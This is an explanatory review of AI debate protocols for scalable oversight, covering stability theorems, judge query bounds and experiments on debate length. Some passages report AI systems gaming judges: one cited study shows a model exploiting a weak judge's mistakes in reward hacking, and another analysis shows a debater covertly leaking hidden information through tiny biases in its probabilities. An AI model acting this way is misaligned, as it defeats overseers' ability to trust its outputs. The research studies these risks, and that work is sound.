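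The theorem requires high precision. With *ρ* = 4 and five levels, 1/*ρ*ᵈ⁺¹ is 1/4,096. To guarantee correct answers to more than 95 per cent of questions, Alice's argument must be stable on all but about 1 question in 410,000. The same limit applies to questions with a part she can't answer. The training result must also be within about 1/410,000 of an exact equilibrium. These conditions are sufficient, but training might succeed with less precision.

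### Does this solve the problem of obfuscated arguments?

Barnes and Christiano asked for a way to distinguish obfuscated arguments from honest ones that look the same. Prover-estimator debate doesn't provide one in general. If an honest argument is correct but unstable, Bob can win by giving its parts low probabilities, just as he would against an obfuscated argument. The proof that a primality test is reliable could lose this way, because one wrong step would invalidate it.

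Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this limit and say that they "mitigate" the problem. They argue that stability matters for usefulness but not for safety. If Alice is dishonest, Bob can win on average even when her argument is unstable and nobody can locate its flaw. If she is honest, she needs only one stable argument, and training rewards her for finding it. The drawback is that the protocol rejects some answers that both debaters know to be true.

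How much this matters depends on how often true answers have stable arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues hope that questions fall into two groups. Debaters could prove exact mathematical claims in a system such as Lean, which checks every step, and use prover-estimator debate for claims based on many pieces of uncertain evidence. This division would help with primality tests, but nobody has shown that it covers most questions people care about. For example, an expert's judgement that a plan will fail may rest on neither a formal proof nor many independent sources.

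### A protocol that checks how fragile an argument is

Li and colleagues, including the three researchers who corrected the theorem, later found a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. It gives a guarantee for every question, and its honest strategies don't depend on the opponent's moves. Before the debate, everyone agrees on a rule for combining the answers to smaller claims, such as majority vote, and on a limit for *ρ*.

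1. Alice answers the question.
2. She splits it into smaller claims and gives an answer to each. If the agreed rule doesn't turn these into her original answer, she loses.
3. Bob calculates *ρ* for her answers. If it is over the limit, she loses.
4. Otherwise Bob picks one of the smaller claims at random, with probabilities that come from the same calculation, and they repeat steps 2 to 4 on it.
5. At the last level, the judge asks a person about the remaining claim. Alice wins if the person agrees with her answer.

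Here *ρ* is the fractional block sensitivity. A set of claims is a block if reversing all of Alice's answers to them would reverse the conclusion. Bob gives each claim a weight of zero or more so that the weights in every block add up to at least 1. The fractional block sensitivity is the smallest total weight that allows this. When Alice's answers are true, it equals the *ρ* of a stable argument.

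Bob picks each claim with probability equal to its weight divided by *ρ*. If Alice's conclusion is false, then some of her answers to the smaller claims must be false, and reversing exactly those answers would give the true conclusion. The false answers therefore form a block, and the weights in a block add up to at least 1. So Bob picks a false answer with probability at least 1/*ρ*, even if he doesn't know which answers are false.

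### Two thirds of the papers, or 50 out of 99

Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 published papers are correct and support it. Alice says that 66 do. For the majority to change, at least 17 of those 66 answers must be false, which would leave 49. Bob can give each of the 66 papers a weight of 1/17, so *ρ* is 66/17, or about 3.9. If two-thirds of the papers support the claim, *ρ* approaches 4 as the number of papers grows.

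If Alice says that only 50 papers support the claim, one false answer could change the result. Each of the 50 papers is then its own block and must have a weight of 1, so *ρ* = 50.

| Papers in favour, according to Alice | False answers needed to change the majority | *ρ* | Bob's chance of picking one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 2% |
| 55 | 6 | 9.2 | 11% |
| 60 | 11 | 5.5 | 18% |
| 66 | 17 | 3.9 | 26% |
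| 80 | 31 | 2.6 | 39% |
| 99 | 50 | 2.0 | 51% |

With a limit of 4, Alice loses at once if she relies on 50 papers, even if she is right about all of them. Li and colleagues consider this reasonable when the evidence consists of human judgements, because a conclusion that depends on many uncertain judgements all being right deserves suspicion. But a correct proof with 99 necessary steps has *ρ* = 99, so it fails the same check.

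If Alice's first answer is false, Bob has at least a 1/*ρ* chance of following the error at each level, so his chance of catching her over *d* levels is at least *ρ*⁻ᵈ. With *ρ* = 4 and *d* = 5, that is at least 1 in 1,024. One debate will usually miss the false answer, so Alice and Bob have to repeat the debate. About 4,700 debates are enough to catch a false answer with 99 per cent probability. Reducing the chance of a miss to at most 1/*n*, where *n* is the size of the question, takes about *ρ*ᵈ × ln *n* debates, or about 7,100 for the same *ρ* and *d* when *n* = 1,000.

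If an honest Alice can answer every smaller claim and keeps *ρ* within the limit, she wins every repetition of the debate, so a single loss is enough to reject her answer. Bob's guarantee holds against every strategy Alice might choose, including those that use unlimited computation. So each side can play honestly without predicting what the other will do.

Checking every branch of the argument, with 99 claims at each split, would mean examining 99⁵ endings, or about 9.5 billion. Broad support at each level reduces that number. If only 50 of the 99 papers supported Alice each time, the bound would be 50⁵, or about 313 million.

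### Why no protocol of this kind can do much better

Li and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound. They treat the judge and an honest Bob as one checker, who sees the whole tree of claims and can exchange any messages with Alice. The checker may ask for *m* human verdicts on the claims at the ends of the branches. If every split has a fractional block sensitivity of at least *ρ*, the checker needs

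*m* ≥ (1 − 2*ε*) × *ρ*ᵈ

verdicts to be right with probability at least 1 − *ε*, whatever the true verdicts are. For *ρ* = 4, five levels and 99 per cent reliability, this is at least 1,004 verdicts. The protocol's 4,700 debates, each with one verdict, are within a factor of five of this bound.

The proof constructs two situations that the checker can hardly tell apart. Alice is right in the first, while in the second a few of the verdicts at the ends of the branches are different and her conclusion is false. Since the checker asks only *m* questions, there is some block of changed verdicts that it has at most an *m*/*ρ*ᵈ chance of asking about. Unless it asks about that block, both situations look the same.

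The count includes verdicts that Bob predicts for himself. With doubly-efficient debate, the judge could ask for a single human verdict after Bob had checked everything, but the debaters would still have to go through every branch.

The argument assumes that the claims at the ends are all different questions, since one verdict could otherwise settle many of them. It also assumes that the checker can learn about human judgement only by asking for verdicts. Li and colleagues conclude that a better protocol would need some other information about how people judge. Shamir's theorem shows how much a checker can gain from reading a program's code, but Li and colleagues find it implausible that anyone could read human judgement in the same way. Weaker structure might still help. They cite work by Liyan Chen, Yael Tauman Kalai and Zoe Xi on checking a single AI system without an opponent. That work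 assumes either that a few wrong verdicts don't matter or that the verdicts follow a simple algebraic pattern.

### What each added level costs

Each added level takes two moves, one for Alice's split and one for Bob's choice, and multiplies the number of debates needed by *ρ*. If the debaters have unlimited computing power, a longer debate can settle harder problems with little extra work for the judge. But if they can't locate the flaw, the number of debates needed grows quickly as levels are added.

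Halving is an example. Both halves have to be right, so *ρ* = 2, which is within a limit of 4. Bob needs only one debate if he can run the computation, because he can dispute the false half every time. If he has to choose at random, his chance of picking the false half in all 40 halvings is 1 in 2⁴⁰, so he would need about as many debates as the computation has steps. Similarly, Alice could split her claim about the 617-digit number into two ranges at each level and pass every check of *ρ*, but the debate would need about 1,000 levels.

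Rearranging an argument helps only if its conclusion has broad support. If 1,024 claims must all be true, Bob has a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding a single false claim, whether Alice splits the argument 1,024 ways at one level, four ways at each of five levels, or two ways at each of ten levels. But if a conclusion depends on a two-thirds majority, Alice can add more papers at the same level without raising *ρ* above about 4. She then has to prepare more answers, but the number of debates Bob needs doesn't increase.

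Someone setting up a debate can therefore choose the number of levels based on the limit on *ρ* and the number of debates they can run. The table assumes 10,000 debates for each question and a 99 per cent chance of catching a false answer.

| Limit on *ρ* | Most levels | Moves in each debate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 | 23 |
| 4 | 5 | 11 |
| 10 | 3 | 7 |
| 50 | 1 | 3 |

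## Checking what the judge must read and whether more moves help

Limiting the number of moves doesn't by itself spare the judge much work. A person would need more than an hour to read a transcript of 100,000 symbols, though an algorithm can read it easily. In *Debate is efficient with your time* (February 2026), Brown-Cohen, Irving and four colleagues ask how few bits a judge can read and still name the right winner. They call this number the problem's debate query complexity.

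In this model, a question has *n* bits and a yes-or-no answer. The debaters have unlimited computing power and take turns writing single bits. The judge reads one bit at a time, from the question or the transcript, and can choose where to look next based on the bits read so far. The total number of bits the judge reads includes bits of the question, but the length of the transcript doesn't count towards it.

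### The single-step challenge

The main tool is the single-step challenge, in which Alice writes out a whole computation and Bob points to one faulty step. Here the computation is a circuit, a network of gates that each combine two bits into one by a fixed rule. For example, an AND gate outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1.

1. Alice writes down the value of every gate.
2. Bob names one gate.
3. The judge reads the gate's number, Alice's value for it and the values of its two inputs.
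4. Bob wins if these values break the gate's rule, or if he has named the final gate and its value contradicts Alice's answer. Otherwise Alice wins.

Suppose a circuit computes (*x*₁ and *x*₂) or (*x*₃ and *x*₄), and the question is 1, 0, 1, 0. The correct output is 0, but Alice claims it is 1.

| Gate | Rule | True value | Alice's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *x*₁ and *x*₂ | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | *x*₃ and *x*₄ | 0 | 1 |
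| 3 | gate 1 or gate 2 | 0 | 1 |

Bob names gate 2. The judge reads Alice's value for it, 1, and its inputs, 1 and 0, and sees that the gate should give 0. If Alice had written the true value for gate 2, her value for gate 3 would not have matched that gate's inputs, so she can move the error to another gate but can't get rid of it.

For a circuit of *s* gates, Bob needs log₂ *s* bits to name one, so the judge reads

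log₂ *s* + 3

bits. With 2²⁰ gates, about a million, this is 20 + 3 = 23 bits.

(*Debate is efficient with your time* uses the name "cross-examination" for this challenge, although nobody questions isolated copies of a debater.)

The debaters could instead trace a path through the circuit, starting from the final gate. At each OR gate, Alice picks an input that she says is 1, and at each AND gate, Bob picks an input that he says is 0. When they reach a bit of the question, the judge looks it up, and Alice wins if it is 1. The judge has to read every choice to know which bit to look up. For a circuit with a million gates in 1,000 layers, the judge reads up to 1,001 bits, compared with 23 for the single-step challenge. But if the circuit has only 20 layers, the judge reads 21 bits, and the debaters write 20 bits instead of about a million.

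### Testing the figure of 20 bits

The first bit the judge reads is always in the same place. The second can be in one of two places, depending on the first, and the third in one of four. A judge who reads *ℓ* bits therefore has at most 2^*ℓ* − 1 possible places to look. If every bit of the question can affect the answer, these places must include all *n* bits, so the judge must read more than log₂ *n* bits. With a million-bit question, 19 bits allow only 524,287 places, so the judge needs at least 20.

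Letting the judge choose at random where to look barely reduces how much it must read. Even a judge that is allowed to be wrong a third of the time must read at least log₂ *n* − 3 bits, or 17 in this example.

The number of queries that Brown-Cohen, Irving and their colleagues prove is enough depends on the size of the circuit Alice has to write out. If the original debate has its own judge, Alice writes out that judge's circuit. The researchers conclude that a million-bit question requires "only around 20 queries", however complex the problem, but 20 is the minimum.

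| Gates in the judge's circuit | Bits the new judge reads, at most | Gate values Alice writes |
|---|---|---|
| *n* | 23 | 125 kilobytes |
| *n*² | 43 | 125 gigabytes |
| *n*³ | 63 | 125 petabytes |

A judge with a circuit of size *n*³ therefore needs to read about 63 bits, three times the published figure. That is still very little, and a cleverer debate might need less. Proving that any particular problem needs much more than the minimum would be hard. If a problem in NP needed log₂ *n* + 6 bits, or 26 here, its circuits would need at least 8*n* gates, because a smaller circuit would allow a debate with less reading. The best lower bound proved so far for such a problem is about 5*n* gates.

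### Logarithmic reading and PSPACE/poly

The main theorem gives the exact power of a judge who reads this little:

**Debates in which the judge reads at most a constant times log *n* bits decide exactly the problems in PSPACE/poly.**

The ending "/poly" means that the algorithm also receives a string of advice. The advice has polynomial length and depends only on the length of the question, so all questions of 1,000 bits come with the same advice. The advice doesn't have to be computable. Suppose we number all computer programs, and the answer to every question of length *n* is "yes" exactly when program *n* halts. No algorithm can solve this problem for every *n*, but one bit of advice per length is enough.

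The theorem includes advice because debate query complexity treats each question length separately. A problem can have one judge for 1,000-bit questions and an unrelated judge for 1,001-bit questions, even if no single algorithm produces both.

The proof that logarithmic reading is enough for PSPACE/poly starts with an ordinary debate of polynomial length. Its judge is a circuit of polynomial size, say *n*ᶜ gates. After the last move, Alice writes out the value each gate takes when the circuit judges this debate, and Bob challenges one gate. The new judge reads *c* × log₂ *n* + 3 bits. Repeating this on the new judge doesn't reduce the reading further.

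The proof in the other direction has three steps.

1. A judge who reads *a* × log₂ *n* bits can look in fewer than *n*ᵃ places.
2. The debaters can skip any exchange in which the judge never looks at either bit. An honest debater imagines some reply from the opponent and continues as if the opponent had given it. At most *n*ᵃ exchanges remain.
3. A table of polynomial size can list where the judge looks next after each possible sequence of bits. This table is the advice.

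The result is a debate of polynomial length with a polynomial-time judge who has advice, and such debates decide only problems in PSPACE/poly.

### Little reading does not mean a short debate

The introduction to *Debate is efficient with your time* says that debates need only a logarithmic number of "steps", but the theorem limits only how much the judge reads. The transcript gets longer, because the debaters add a record of the judge's whole computation. If we count each uninterrupted statement as one move, the challenge adds at most two moves, but Alice's move can be extremely long.

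This difference changes what a debate can decide. A debate whose whole transcript has only logarithmically many bits can decide only problems in P. In the theorem, the judge also reads only logarithmically many bits, but Alice has committed to polynomially many and doesn't know which of them Bob will challenge.

The debaters again have unlimited computation. They don't need it for the challenge itself, since both can evaluate a polynomial-size circuit in polynomial time. But playing the original debate well may take exponential time, and if Bob misses the flaw there, checking the judge's computation won't reveal it. Brown-Cohen, Irving and their colleagues leave open whether the judge can still read only a logarithmic amount when the debaters have limited computation.

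They also leave open what happens when the judge is a person or a large language model. The challenge needs a judge whose reasoning can be written out gate by gate. Alice could in principle write out every operation of a language model, but not every step of a person's thinking. Nobody has tested whether a judge needs to read only a logarithmic amount to decide debates between real language models.

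### Judges who can follow only a few statements at a time

Irving and colleagues consider a related limit, in which a debate has 100 statements but the judge can follow only three consecutive statements at a time. The PSPACE theorem still holds if each statement has polynomial size. A novice can judge a game of Go this way by checking that each move is legal and then counting the final score.

This works because each Go position contains almost everything the players need to continue. Other debates can work the same way. In halving, Alice can restate both ends of the disputed part each time she gives a midpoint. The judge then checks her new statement against her previous one and Bob's choice to see that she has copied the right ends.

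If a later statement could depend on any earlier one, each statement would have to repeat all the earlier ones. In a debate of 100 moves with 1,000 new symbols each, the last statement would contain 100,000 symbols and the whole transcript about 5 million. These lengths are still polynomial, but the repetition wouldn't help a person with a short attention span.

Irving and colleagues warn that people may judge less accurately when they see only part of a debate at a time. A debate of 100 statements has 98 groups of three consecutive statements. If the judge has a 1 per cent chance of misreading each group, the chance of at least one mistake is 63 per cent. Letting the opponent point to one faulty group would help, because the judge would then need to read only that group correctly.

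That remedy fails if no group looks faulty. The meaning of a word can shift slightly with each use, so that any three consecutive statements are consistent but the first and last are not. The formal model excludes this because every symbol has a fixed meaning.

### Early experiments on length

In the theory, more moves let a debate settle harder problems. Experiments test only whether real judges are more accurate after longer debates about particular questions.

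The 2018 experiment with handwritten digits compared debates of four and six moves, with one pixel revealed per move. The two extra moves raised the judge's accuracy by 3.7 percentage points, from 85.2% to 88.9%. Without a debate, showing the judge two more random pixels raised accuracy by 11.2 points.

The added moves helped more when the liar didn't have to name a digit in advance, raising the honest debater's win rate by 14.7 points. Speaking last also helped more in that version. It raised the honest debater's win rate by 17 points with four pixels and 14 with six, but by only about 3 points when the liar had to name a digit in advance.

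A longer debate revealed more of the image, so these results don't show whether the extra moves helped as replies or only as evidence. Irving and colleagues also trained different judges, one on four pixels and another on six.

Experiments with language can separate the two more easily. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained a Llama 3 model with eight billion parameters to debate questions about short stories. The judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, could see only the passages that the debaters quoted. It was equally accurate whether each debater spoke once or twice, for a total of two or four moves.

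Another comparison also suggests that most of the benefit comes from hearing both sides rather than from the replies. The judge was right 77% of the time in the longer debates, and 75% of the time when it instead read two speeches from each side, each written without access to the other side's arguments. However, the models that wrote those speeches had trained without an opponent. Arnesen and colleagues suggest that the debaters may have been poor at refuting each other, or that the judge may not have benefited from their refutations.

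They report that two other studies from 2024, one led by Akbir Khan and the other by Zachary Kenton, also found no gain from more rounds. Khan's team compared debates of one round (two moves) with debates of three rounds (six moves).

A 2023 experiment with human debaters, led by Julian Michael, is sometimes taken as evidence that longer debates help, but it doesn't isolate the effect of length. Its debates ended only when the judge chose to stop, and they improved the judges' accuracy, while earlier debates of one or two rounds on the same kind of question had not. According to Arnesen and colleagues, Michael's team gave their length as one reason. But Michael's judges could also question the debaters, and they couldn't read the story being debated, whereas the earlier judges could read it for a limited time.

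### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

Few recent experiments vary the length of a debate between opponents before a judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports one of the most direct. One model proposed a solution, and a critic said whether it agreed. Both then argued for two rounds before a weaker model judged the solution. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 test.

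The experiments covered five pairings of debater and judge. The score averages how well the judge recognises correct and incorrect solutions. Compared with letting only the proposer argue, debate raised this score by 14 to 16 points in three pairings, including one in which Claude Opus 4.5 judged Claude Opus 4.6. It made no significant difference in the other two. Removing the rebuttals didn't measurably change the judge's performance, so nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening.

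The choice of tasks may explain much of this. If a program is wrong, the critic can name an input on which it fails, and the judge can check that input. The theory would predict that two moves are often enough for such questions. A third or fourth move should help only if the critic's objection is hard to check.

Additional moves may also be worth more in training than in a single evaluation. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style maths problems. The weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite supplied the reward by judging whether the final answers were correct. They compared three lengths:

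- one move, in which Alice gives a solution
- two moves, in which Bob then criticises it
- three moves, in which Alice also replies.

With one move, Alice soon learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, and her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. With two moves, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and Alice's peak accuracy was 74.7% instead of 72.6%. Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%. When Kenton and colleagues used an even weaker judge, Alice learned to exploit it faster, but a further round of debate made up for this. This is the clearest sign in these experiments that a third move can help.

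Statement length also mattered. In early runs without a word limit, Bob's critiques kept growing and he won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long text. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this, but they can also prevent a critic from explaining a subtle flaw.

*Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) tested a wider range of lengths. Its system, built on Qwen3-14B, held a debate before judging responses to attempts to bypass an AI system's safeguards. Most of the gain in agreement with the benchmark's labels came from the first round. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement rose from 0.57 without debate to 0.70 after one round and 0.73 after three, then slipped to 0.72 after five. Five rounds cost nearly four times as much as judging without debate.

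Many other recent papers use "debate" to mean a discussion in which several models share and revise their answers, usually without a judge or opposing sides. These papers are weaker evidence about the debates in the theorem, and their results on length differ.

- *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (2025) tested one to five rounds between two models and found the highest accuracy, 79.7%, after one. In longer discussions, one model sometimes got stuck in a loop.
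- *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) found that accuracy levelled off or fluctuated as rounds increased. Going from two models to six helped more, raising accuracy on one set of maths problems from 53.4% to 56.6%.
- *When Order Matters* (2026) found most of the gain between the first and fourth rounds, in a pilot with 50 graduate-level science questions.
- *WISE* (2025) found that accuracy on visual puzzles kept rising with more rounds. One of its two measures counts a puzzle as solved if any round so far produced the right answer, so that measure can't fall.

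*Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) notes that many studies stop at three or four rounds and that harder tasks tend to benefit from more rounds than easy ones do.

None of these experiments uses questions known to need a certain number of moves. If one good objection can settle a question, finding that extra moves don't help is little evidence about harder questions. A direct test of the theory could use logical formulas with two, four or eight alternating quantifiers, and give the debaters either enough moves or too few. If extra moves made no difference on these formulas, the debaters or the judge would be failing to use them.

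### Information that builds up over a long debate

A longer debate also gives a debater more chances to influence the judge on matters outside the question. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, study this in the doubly-efficient protocol, where Alice states a probability for every step of a random computation. In their example, the question is whether a bridge is unsafe. Alice argues honestly that it is, but chooses evidence that also hints that poor maintenance caused the damage.

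In the formal version, Alice knows whether a hidden fact is true. She shifts every probability up by a tiny amount Δ if it is, and down by Δ if it isn't. Bob can't distinguish a small enough shift from ordinary sampling error, so the shift hardly affects her chance of winning. The debaters use her probabilities to generate the computation's random bits, which the judge sees. Over many steps, these bits contain slightly too many ones or slightly too few.

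Holland and colleagues prove that the information this reveals grows at least in proportion to Δ² × *T*, where *T* is the number of rounds, until it approaches all the information about the hidden fact. (Their discussion gives Δ × *T*, but the theorem has Δ² × *T*.) Before that point, doubling the number of rounds doubles the guaranteed minimum, and doubling the shift quadruples it.

For the least sensitive computations in the previous section, with *K* = 1, their theorem covers shifts of up to 1/2,400, or about 0.04 percentage points. Suppose every bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. After 5.76 million rounds, Alice's shift has added or removed about 2,400 ones, while the typical random variation is about 1,200. Someone who knew the true probabilities could then guess the hidden fact correctly about 98 per cent of the time, compared with about 84 per cent after a quarter as many rounds.

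This proof covers one strategy and isn't evidence that trained debaters use it. But it shows that a correct verdict doesn't guarantee a harmless transcript, and that the risk can grow with length even if no single statement is noticeably wrong.

Holland and colleagues suggest letting Bob challenge Alice's average error over many recent rounds as well as her error in a single round. Random errors mostly cancel out in an average, but a constant shift does not. Averaging over 256 rounds is enough to catch a shift of 1/2,400 when *K* = 1, and leaves Alice at most a 1 in 150 chance of winning. Smaller shifts can go undetected unless the average covers more rounds. The judge has to check every round in the average, so this protection undoes some of the reduction in the judge's work.
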